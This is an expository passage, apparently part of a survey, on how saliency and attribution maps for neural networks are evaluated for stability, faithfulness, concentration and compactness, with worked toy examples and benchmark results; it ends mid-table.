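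Existing methods are often unstable. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a little noise to pictures of handwritten digits, the network's confidence barely changed, but the heatmaps changed considerably, LIME's most of all. They also searched for a small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would change its gradient map as much as possible. The new photograph looked the same, and the network's confidence only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map was very different.

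Researchers define stability differently. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one definition that requires similar explanations for similar cases, and another that requires explanations to change little when unimportant features vary slightly. The second definition is more precise but harder to apply, because one must already know which features the network ignores.

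### The Lipschitz estimate and sensitivity

Let Φ(x) be the map for input x, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The measure that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides the change in the map by the change in the input and takes the worst case among inputs x′ within a small distance ε:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

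A lower value means a more stable map. Nobody can try every x′, so a computer searches for one that gives a high value. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 trials per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. The true maximum may therefore be higher than the estimate. For data made up of categories, where a tiny change makes no sense, they compared real cases from the test set instead.

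Yeh and colleagues leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a radius r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean over randomly chosen y:

average sensitivity = E ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖

The maximum is more relevant if someone might tamper with the input, and the average is closer to what a user would normally see. Doubling every number in a map doubles all three measures, so researchers need to put maps on a common scale before comparing methods.

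### An exact map that is unstable

A single artificial neuron is enough to show the problem with these measures. Let f = max(0, x₁ − x₂), so the score is the difference between two features when that difference is positive, and zero otherwise. Many networks consist largely of such units, known as ReLUs. The table gives two maps for each of two nearby inputs, with a baseline value of 0 for the Shapley map:

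| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | Gradient map | Shapley map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 0.01 | (1, −1) | (0.51, −0.5) |
| (0.99, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.495, −0.495) |

The gradient map changes by √2 (about 1.41) while the input changes by only 0.02, a ratio of about 71. Yet the gradient is exact at both inputs, since a small rise in x₁ raises the score at the upper input and has no effect at the lower one. If the inputs were ten times closer together, the ratio would be about 707. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because the Lipschitz measure can grow without limit for gradient maps of ReLU networks. Here max-sensitivity stays at 1.41 however close the inputs are. Average sensitivity around (1.01, 1) with a radius of 0.02 is about 0.4, because only 28% of the nearby inputs lie on the flat side.

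The Shapley map barely changes, with a ratio of about 0.8. Both maps are correct, but the Shapley map describes the effect of removing features altogether, while the gradient describes the effect of changing them slightly. The effect of slight changes does disappear at the boundary, so instability does not prove that a map is wrong.

Stability also does not prove that a map is true. A map that gives every feature the same relevance for every input is perfectly stable but contains no information. Yeh and colleagues note that such a map gets the best possible max-sensitivity score. A method that always marked the dog and never the grass, as in map B, would also be stable.

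Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether a heatmap should be stable when the network itself is not, and they think the answer depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a network wants to see every influence on its decision, including background noise that matters in one picture but not in the next, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs only the influences that persist. A lay reader who must accept or reject a decision seems closer to the person debugging. If slight noise in the picture changes what the network relies on, a more stable map would hide a good reason to distrust the decision.

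### Smoothing a map

SmoothGrad makes gradient maps more stable by adding noise to many copies of the input and averaging their maps. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the two gradient maps in the table become (0.53, −0.53) and (0.47, −0.47), and the ratio falls from 71 to about 4. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that this ratio has an upper limit for SmoothGrad, and that the limit falls as the standard deviation of the noise increases. But the smoothed map at (0.99, 1) gives relevance to both features, although a tiny change to either has no effect there.

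Yeh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, smoothing a map lowers its infidelity as well as its sensitivity. On the digits where smoothing lowered the infidelity of gradient maps, it also cut their max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. But on small colour photographs, smoothing left the max-sensitivity of gradient maps multiplied by the input at 1.15. On larger photographs, the map that Yeh and colleagues had optimised for infidelity was the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33, compared with 0.59 for smoothed gradients.

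Sarpong and Commey conclude that the conflict is between describing the network at one exact input and describing its average behaviour nearby, and that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed. A smoothed map can describe that average behaviour well, but readers should know that it describes an average.

### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the earlier measures assume the network behaves in the same way on both inputs. A network can reach the same answer through different neurons, and then a faithful map ought to change. They therefore compare the change in the map with a change in the network. Their three measures share a numerator, the proportional change in each relevance:

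relative input stability = max ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

relative representation stability = max ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖

relative output stability = max ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

Here h(x) is the activations of a layer inside the network, and f(x) is the network's output scores before it turns them into probabilities. The divisions inside the bars apply to each feature or neuron separately. The maximum covers only nearby inputs that the network puts in the same class, and a small minimum value keeps the denominator above zero. A high value means an unstable map, despite the names of the measures.

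For the gradient map of the single neuron, starting from (1.01, 1) and assuming both inputs belong to the same class, the measures give very different results:

| Divided by the change in | Size of that change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2% | 71 |
| Output | 0.01 | 141 |
| Internal activation | 100% | 1.4 |

Dividing by the change in the output makes the exact map look even worse, because the output hardly changes. Only the version that uses internal activations reflects that the neuron has switched off, but in a large network its value would depend on which layer the researcher chose. None of the three versions works when starting from (0.99, 1), because the relevances there are zero and the numerator divides by them.

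Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on three datasets, which covered bank clients, defendants and earners. They used 100 cases from each dataset and 50 slightly altered copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable, by an average margin of 12.7%, when they divided the change in the explanation by the change in the network's activations or output.

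The choice of stability formula can reverse a ranking of attribution methods. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) ranks eight versions of three methods. The three versions of LIME came near the bottom on the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, with average ranks between 6.4 and 7.6, but rose to between 2.7 and 3.4 on relative input stability. The three versions of VARSHAP, the method the paper proposes, fell from ranks of 1.7 to 3.3 down to ranks of 5.9 to 6.9. They probably fell because VARSHAP's maps concentrate relevance on few features and leave the other relevances close to zero, where a tiny absolute change is a large proportional one.

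Researchers still use these measures, although they take a lot of computation. For this reason, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) computed relative output stability on only 100 samples in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*. They compared three methods on recordings of speech and sleep, each in three signal representations. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the most stable in all six comparisons, while a version of RISE for sound frequencies had the best insertion and deletion values in all six.

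### Separating the map's instability from the network's

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that a poor score on existing measures often reflects a weakness of the network rather than of the attribution method. These measures count two inputs as similar if they look alike or have similar pixel values, but the network may treat them quite differently. When the researchers added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%, although the copies were still numerically close to the original.

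They therefore require similar inputs to have similar scores as well. An input x̃ counts as similar to x if

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the score for the predicted class. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness or OSR, is the average distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̃)‖ between the maps of such inputs, so a lower value is better. To find the inputs, they train a small image generator for every image they want to test. A second network learns to tell the generator's images from about 1,500 copies of the original, which forces the generator to stay close to it. Additional terms in the training control the score and keep the predicted class the same. This takes about 46 seconds for a small colour photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

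For each of three image collections, Kiourti and colleagues trained one network properly and stopped another after one or two passes through the data. On the X-rays, the two networks had accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5%. A measure of the attribution method alone, they argue, should rank the methods in the same order for both networks. OSR did so on all three collections, but average sensitivity did not:

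| Images | Attribution method | Rank with the good network | Rank with the poor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | SmoothGrad | second | first |
| Small colour photographs | Integrated gradients | last | fourth |
| Chest X-rays | Guided backpropagation | third | last |

This supports their claim that average sensitivity depends partly on the network. It is weaker evidence that OSR ranks the methods correctly, since any measure that always gave the same order would be just as consistent. Inputs that OSR treats as similar can also differ a good deal. Kiourti and colleagues set δ to 5 in the examples they show. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in one score divides the odds of that class by about 150.

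OSR doesn't solve the single-neuron problem either. The two inputs' scores differ by 0.01, so OSR would count them as similar and still give the exact gradient map a bad value. Two inputs can have the same score for different reasons, which is why Agarwal and colleagues looked at internal activations.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, while integrated gradients was less stable and more faithful. They ask whether there has to be a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. Part of the difference in faithfulness may come from how they compared the methods. Yeh and colleagues point out that one must multiply a plain gradient by the input before using it to predict the effect of removing a feature. Integrated gradients already includes this multiplication, but SmoothGrad normally does not.

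### The randomisation test

A method that ignored the network altogether could do very well on every measure of stability under changes to the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed a test to catch such methods. It works as follows:

1. Compute the maps of a trained network for a set of images.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the maps for the same images again.
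3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new maps are to the original ones.

A method fails if its maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomized, because it cannot be explaining what the network learned. In the dog example, random weights of 1, −2, 0 and 3 would change the relevance map from (4, 2, 3, 0) to (1, −2, 0, 3). A method that only traced the dog's outline would produce the same map with either set of weights.

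Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by those of Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation's maps looked almost the same however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no trained network.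 The edges often coincided with what a person would expect the network to use.

Results for integrated gradients depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the relevances. When they did, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. This happened because the method multiplies gradients by the input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map whatever the network's weights are. It also found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

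A lay reader would find this hard to notice. A heatmap of absolute values can show a clear bird even when the network's upper layers have random weights, and the reader may conclude that the network recognised the bird.

### Objections to the test

Some failures come from the way researchers prepare the maps. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly responded to an early version of the test by randomising a network for digits and examining integrated gradients, which passes if the maps keep their signs. Yeh and colleagues later found the same pattern when they randomised the last layer of a network for photographs. The rank correlation for integrated gradients was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without.

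Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed criticism of the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that the test disagrees with faithfulness measures. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do worse than plain gradients on the test. But when they replaced the 30 most relevant regions of each photograph with blurred copies, both methods found the important regions much better than gradients did.

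One cause is noise. A common way to compare the maps is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each map varies within a small patch, σ_AB measures how far the two maps vary together, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise do not vary together, so σ_AB is about zero and the similarity is very low. The test treats this as an excellent result. Adding random speckles to a method's maps would therefore improve its score, and gradients of deep networks are already noisy.

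The other cause is that a partly randomised network keeps some of its original computation. Randomising only the weight of the grass in the dog example would still leave the true map with 4 points for the head and 2 for the body. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores, so a faithful map should stay much the same.

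Even without skip connections, later layers can use only what earlier layers pass on. When Binder and colleagues randomised all but the early layers of a network, a lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant in the heatmaps because the early layers barely responded to such uniform surfaces. Strongly active regions also tend to remain important. By their theorem, if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one in at most about 3% of cases when the weights are random.

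Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, identify the choice of task as a further problem. In ordinary photographs, the object has the clearest edges and is usually also what the trained network relies on. Maps can therefore look alike before and after randomisation even if the method responds to the weights. On tasks they built to avoid this overlap, guided backpropagation also passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes more generally that a failure with one combination of method, network and task does not show that the method ignores the weights in every case.

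### Repairing the test or the maps

None of these critics denies that a map should depend on the network. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest measuring the change only in the parts of the input to which the early layers respond, or leaving out the relevance that flows through skip connections. Both repairs would remove similarity that a faithful map ought to have. But Binder and colleagues admit that these repairs are hard to define in general and that some would work only for particular types of network. Keeping the signs is simpler, but it helps only with methods whose signs are meaningful.

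*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original version of the randomisation test. It randomises its network from the deepest layer upwards and reports the absolute rank correlation between the maps, without correcting for the invariances that Binder and colleagues describe.

Another response is to change the maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes relevances for all the labels, makes the labels compete for each pixel, and sets the pixel to zero if the chosen label loses. With this change, layer-wise relevance propagation and the product of gradient and input both pass the sanity checks. The competition may remove irrelevant pixels, as the paper suggests, but passing is weaker evidence for a method modified in order to pass. The paper also calls for checks that disrupt the network less.

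## Concentration on the object and on few features

Measuring concentration requires knowing where the object is, whereas faithfulness and stability can be tested without any information about what a picture shows. Compactness is separate from concentration because the few features that receive relevance can be anywhere in the picture. A map of the dog photograph with all 9 points on the grass would be as compact as possible but have a concentration of zero. A map that spread the points evenly over every pixel of the dog would have perfect concentration but be much less compact.

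### From one pixel to the whole map

In the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, only the most relevant pixel counts. It is a hit if it lies on an object of the class in question and a miss if it does not:

pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The result is an average over all classes. Zhang and colleagues also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the object, because some of the maps they compared had only 7 cells along the shorter side of the image.

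The pointing game is easy on many photographs. A rule that ignores the network and always points at the centre of the image was right 69.5% of the time on PASCAL VOC07, a collection of everyday photographs, while layer-wise relevance propagation reached only 68.1% on one of the networks. On COCO, whose images often contain several kinds of object, the centre rule reached 27.7%. The best method in the comparison scored 85.1% on VOC07 and 53.8% on COCO.

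Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call the pointing game "extremely loose" because the result depends on a single pixel. In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) show heatmaps for a zebra and a person that both counted as hits, even though 61.6% of the relevance lay on the zebra and only 14.7% on the person. A heatmap for a horse counted as a miss, although 64.6% of its relevance lay on the horse.

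Two measures from Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is concentration in its plainest form. The mask is the set of pixels that belong to the object:

mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / relevance in the whole image

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the mask contains K pixels, one takes the K most relevant pixels in the image and counts how many of them lie inside it:

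rank accuracy = number of the top K pixels inside the mask / K

Raatikainen and Rahtu's Weighting Game is mass accuracy with the mask widened by four pixels on every side. They widen it because the area just outside an object's edge may also help a network recognise the object.

In the dog photograph, the head and body are the object, so K is 2:

| Measure | Map A (true) | Map B (false) |
|---|---|---|
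| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Mass accuracy | 6/9 = 0.67 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Rank accuracy | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1.0 |

The false map ties in the pointing game and scores better on the other two measures. The Weighting Game would give almost the same values as mass accuracy, but map A's value would be slightly higher because the wider mask would include a strip of lawn around the dog's paws.

These numbers also depend on the size of the object. A map that spread its relevance evenly would have a mass accuracy equal to the share of the picture the object covers, which is 0.5 here. Randomly ordered patches would also have an average rank accuracy of 0.5, so map A does no better than chance on rank accuracy, although it is exactly right. With one network, Grad-CAM scored 30.5% in the Weighting Game on COCO for all objects, but 11.9% for objects that covered less than a tenth of the image.

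### Relevance that counts against the decision

All these formulas assume that no relevance is negative. Suppose a different network computed 4·head + 2·body − 3·grass. Its true map for the photograph would be (4, 2, −3, 0), and the mass accuracy would depend on how one treats the −3:

| Treatment of negative relevance | Calculation | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sign | 6/3 | 2.00 |
| Set it to zero | 6/6 | 1.00 |
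| Use absolute values | 6/9 | 0.67 |
| Square every value | 20/29 | 0.69 |

A share of 200% makes no sense, so researchers use one of the other three options. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) sets negative values to zero, which in this example would hide the network's use of the grass. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) takes absolute values, so relevance for and against the decision counts equally.

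Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning the separate values for red, green and blue into one positive number per pixel, and reported the best result for each attribution method. The conversions that square the values gave the highest mass accuracy. Squaring gives more weight to the strongest pixels, so it can raise the score of a map that was already concentrated. It would raise map B's score from 0.89 to 0.97, but map A's only from 0.67 to 0.69. Mass accuracies from two papers are comparable only if both papers made the values positive in the same way.

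### Entropy and the Gini index

Compactness needs no mask. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when a few features hold most of the relevance. One first divides each relevance by the total, so that the shares pᵢ add up to 1:

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A feature with no relevance adds nothing to the sum. Map A has the shares 4/9, 2/9, 3/9 and 0, which give an entropy of 1.06 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Map B has an entropy of 0.94 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equally relevant patches that would be just as spread out. This number is 2.9 for map A and 2.6 for map B.

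The maximum entropy grows with the number of features. Frehr and colleagues compared explanations of time series with different numbers of elements, so they reported entropy as a percentage of its maximum. With four patches the maximum is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which puts map A at 77% and map B at 68%. They also point out that entropy does not depend on position. A map can have low entropy and still consist of isolated specks all over the input, so they also measured how much the relevance differs between neighbouring elements.

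The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures the same property in the opposite direction. One sorts the n relevances from smallest to largest, writes R₍ᵢ₎ for the one in position i, and computes

Gini index = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) R₍ᵢ₎ / (n × Σᵢ R₍ᵢ₎)

The index is 0 when all features have the same relevance and (n − 1)/n when one of the n features has all the relevance. For map A, the sorted values 0, 2, 3 and 4 give (−2 + 3 + 12)/36 = 0.36. For map B, the values 0, 1, 3 and 5 give (−1 + 3 + 15)/36 = 0.47. Map B, the false map, is more compact by both measures.

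A compact map is easier to understand, but a network may have used many features. If every patch had contributed 2.25 of the 9 points, the true map would have the highest possible entropy and a Gini index of 0, and any more compact map would be wrong.

### Why a good map need not lie on the object

Anyone who ranks attribution methods by concentration relies on an argument like this:

1. The network correctly answered "dog".
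2. A network that correctly answers "dog" gets its evidence from the pixels that show the dog.
3. A faithful map puts relevance where the network got its evidence.
4. So a faithful map puts its relevance on the dog.
5. So the more relevance a map puts on the dog, the more faithful it is.

The weak point is the assumption that the network gets its evidence from the dog. People usually look at the map because they don't know whether this is true. In the example it is false, because the network uses the grass as evidence. Arras and colleagues mention real classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, or found a herd of sheep in a picture of empty green hills.

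The last step fails even for a network that uses only the dog. Suppose a second network computes 6·head + 3·body. A map that put all 9 points on the body would have perfect mass accuracy but be wrong about both patches. Tjoa and Guan account for this in their drawings of cells, some of which differ only in whether a bar crosses the cell. They mark the bar separately from the rest of the cell because a map can highlight the cell and still miss what distinguishes it from another type.

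A low value is ambiguous for the same reason. The second network also gives the photograph 9 points. If a faulty method returned the map (4, 2, 3, 0) for the second network, that map would have a mass accuracy of 0.67, the same as map A for the original network. Map A has a low value because the original network relies on the grass, while the second network's map has a low value because the map is wrong. The values are the same because the calculation uses only the map and the mask.

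Researchers have to decide between these readings on other grounds. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the evidence for "father" in a family photograph, the heatmap concentrated on the child, which they took as a sign that their network associated fathers with children. When the heatmap for a sink concentrated on the tap, they counted it as a failure and suggested that the network confused the two because they often appear together. If so, the heatmap may have been correct. In the Weighting Game on COCO, none of six methods put more than 31% of its relevance inside the masks on any of four networks. This could mean that the maps were poor, that the networks relied heavily on the surroundings, or both.

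One solution is to first show that the maps are faithful and then use concentration to study the network. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) did this with the outside-inside relevance ratio, which divides the average relevance of pixels outside the object's box by the average inside it. An even map has a ratio of 1 whatever the size of the object. Map A has a ratio of 1.5/3 = 0.5 and map B has 0.5/4 = 0.125. The paper compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier, whose maps had first done better than a random order in a removal test.

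The two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the older one relied mostly on a copyright tag in the corner of many horse pictures, and it recognised boats by the water, so in this case low concentration on the object correctly indicated a problem with the classifier.

### Questions about rendered objects

The other solution is to build a task in which the relevant region is known, so that a low value is evidence of a poor heatmap. Arras and colleagues did this with CLEVR-XAI, a set of 10,000 computer-generated images. Each shows 3 to 10 simple objects, such as cubes and spheres, in random places on a plain grey surface. The network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere made of?" For 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on a single object, whose pixels form the mask. Another 100,000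 questions involve comparing, counting or locating objects, and they have several possible masks.

Changing the question changes the relevant object while the picture stays the same, so a method can't do well by always marking the centre or the most striking object. The images also come from the same source as the training data, with nothing removed, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For its correct answers, the average results were:

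| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The last column helps to show where the misplaced relevance fell. Integrated gradients put 29% of its relevance outside the target, but only 3% on the empty background, so nearly all of the rest fell on other objects. Gradient maps put about a third of their relevance on the grey surface, which contains no information about any object except perhaps its shadow.

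These are the best results from several variants of each method, which Arras and colleagues compared using the same masks. Integrated gradients did best with a grey baseline, and with the usual black one both its accuracies fell to 0.27. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Someone who wants to explain a network's decision about an ordinary photograph has no such masks and so can't tune a method this way.

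The network may also have used more than the target object. It has to find the cyan sphere among the other objects before it can report the material, and this type of network compares pairs of positions in the image. Some relevance on other objects could therefore be correct. Arras and colleagues also concede that a network could use shadows, which lie outside the masks, to recognise shapes. They checked the questions about colour separately, because only the object itself shows its colour. On these questions, layer-wise relevance propagation had a mass accuracy of 0.87 and integrated gradients had 0.70. Shadows therefore don't seem to explain much of the result, although the network still has to find the right object to name its colour.

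The values also rose with the network's confidence. For answers given with near-total confidence, layer-wise relevance propagation reached a mass accuracy of 0.90. Arras and colleagues suggest that relevance may spread over several objects when the network's confidence is low. If so, part of the missing accuracy would be due to the network rather than the explanation method.

### Mosaics of several photographs

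Mosaics allow a similar test with real photographs. Arias-Duart and colleagues put four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two of the target class and two of other classes, and asked each method to explain the target class. Their Focus score is the share of positive relevance on the two target photographs:

Focus = positive relevance on the target photographs / positive relevance in the whole mosaic

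Grad-CAM explanations of a network trained to tell cats from dogs had an average Focus of 0.94 for "cat". With random weights in the same network, the average fell to 0.49, close to the chance level of 0.5. Focus does not measure whether the relevance lies on the object within a photograph, so a network can use the lawn around a dog without lowering the score.

Arias-Duart and colleagues tested the methods on three types of network and four collections of images. The averages for these combinations covered the following ranges, with LIME tested on only two of the collections:

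| Method | Lowest Focus | Highest Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The score is based on the assumption that evidence for a class appears mainly in photographs of that class, which is not always true. In a mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Focus was only 0.49, because Grad-CAM put relevance on the round scale on an iguana's jaw. This scale resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers, so the network may have taken it as evidence for "peacock". Arias-Duart and colleagues assume that the network is right when they use the score to rank attribution methods, but that the map is right when they later use such low scores to find flaws in a network.

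Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) extend the Focus score to negative relevance in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They count positive relevance as a true positive on a target photograph and a false positive on any other. Negative relevance counts as a false negative on a target photograph and a true negative on any other. Focus then equals precision, and other standard measures can also be computed, such as specificity, the share of relevance on the non-target photographs that is negative. If those photographs have 2 points of positive relevance and 3 of negative relevance, specificity is 3/5, while the negative relevance is not counted in Focus. The extension works only for methods whose maps show both positive and negative relevance, which excludes Grad-CAM.

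*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) removes the doubt about the network by changing the network. In its DiFull test, the four photographs pass through the network separately, and each has its own final classifier with no connection to the other three photographs. Nothing outside a photograph can then affect its score, so any relevance that the heatmap for that score assigns outside the photograph is certainly wrong.

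They also place a second photograph of the target class in the opposite corner, to detect methods that mark everything typical of the class whether or not the network used it. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM marked a butterfly in a corner that could not have influenced the score. This probably happens because Grad-CAM's weight for a learned pattern applies to the whole image, so if a pattern matters in one corner, Grad-CAM also marks it in another.

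With DiFull, we know for certain where relevance should not be, but not how a method should divide it within the right photograph. Rao and colleagues admit that a network with such disconnected parts is artificial. They also object to the usual comparisons, because Grad-CAM normally explains only a network's last layers, while gradient methods explain the whole network. When they applied the methods to the same layer, the differences between some of them almost disappeared.

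### Planted cues

Researchers can also design training data so that a network must use a particular region to predict well. Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of birds and relabeled each one by tossing a coin, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered every photograph with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Apart from chance, a network could exceed 50% accuracy only by using these alterations.

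Earlier datasets of this kind lacked the random labels. One always showed dogs and birds in front of particular backgrounds, and its creators concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, so a correct map would not necessarily mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues also count the place where a watermark would have been as relevant, because a network can use the watermark's absence as evidence.

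Of 100 trained networks, 70% exceeded an accuracy of 95%. For these, nearly all the relevance should lie in the altered region. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% of absolute relevance there, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. No method came consistently close to 100%. The methods tended to identify the presence of a watermark more reliably than its absence, so a lay reader could be misled about why the network gave a negative answer.

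A similar test on beer reviews produced an even weaker result. Zhou and colleagues labelled reviews at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was more than 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using these words. Some people read attention weights, which are numbers inside the network, as a relevance map for text. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

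### From built tasks to ordinary photographs

The rankings differ between these tasks. Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI but had one of the highest scores on mosaics, while integrated gradients did well on CLEVR-XAI but was often close to chance on mosaics. At least three differences between the tests could explain this. First, Arias-Duart and colleagues used a black baseline for integrated gradients, which had ruined the method's results on CLEVR-XAI. Second, they counted only positive relevance, whereas squaring the values worked best for mass accuracy on CLEVR-XAI. Third, a quarter of a mosaic is a large target that even a coarse map can hit, while many CLEVR-XAI objects are small. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 on the larger CLEVR-XAI objects.

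In ordinary photographs, the object and its surroundings often both predict the class, so no single region is the right answer. Zhou and colleagues show how quickly the truth becomes uncertain in this case. Let r be the probability that a photograph keeps its original label. At r = 0.5, only the planted cue predicts the label. As r rises, the birds become informative too. For a network that makes no mistakes, dividing the credit for its accuracy by the Shapley value gives

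share of the cue ≥ 1.5 − r

At r = 0.5, the cue must receive all the credit. At r = 1, where the bird and the cue both predict the label perfectly, any share between 50% and 100% is possible, depending on what the network learned. A dog on a lawn resembles the second case if most dogs in the training data also stood on grass.

Failures on built tasks are therefore easier to interpret than successes. If a method misses a watermark that is the network's only source of information, there is little reason to trust it to find an unknown cue in an X-ray. A success shows that the method works for that kind of network and cue. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it to explain any real network, by training a similar network that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. A method that passes may still miss a hidden flaw in real data, because such a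 flaw is more likely to be faint, and in their own results SHAP found faint watermarks less easily than conspicuous ones.

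## Disagreement between measures and tests of the measures

The two maps of the dog photograph rank differently on different measures. The true map A scores better on AOPC and infidelity, while the false map B scores better on mass accuracy and the Gini index. These results don't contradict each other, because faithfulness, concentration and compactness are different properties. Disagreement among measures of faithfulness alone is harder to explain.

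### Three measures of faithfulness, three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some network and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders, with no tie on either measure. The three researchers prove with one small example that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

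The example is a network with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The features interact, so one can't work out from these drops what a pair of features is worth on its own. Features 1 and 2 alone give a score of 1, features 2 and 3 give 7, features 3 and 4 give 6, and features 1 and 4 give 5. The proof compares three maps, using single removals for infidelity and each map's two highest features for the other measures:

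| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
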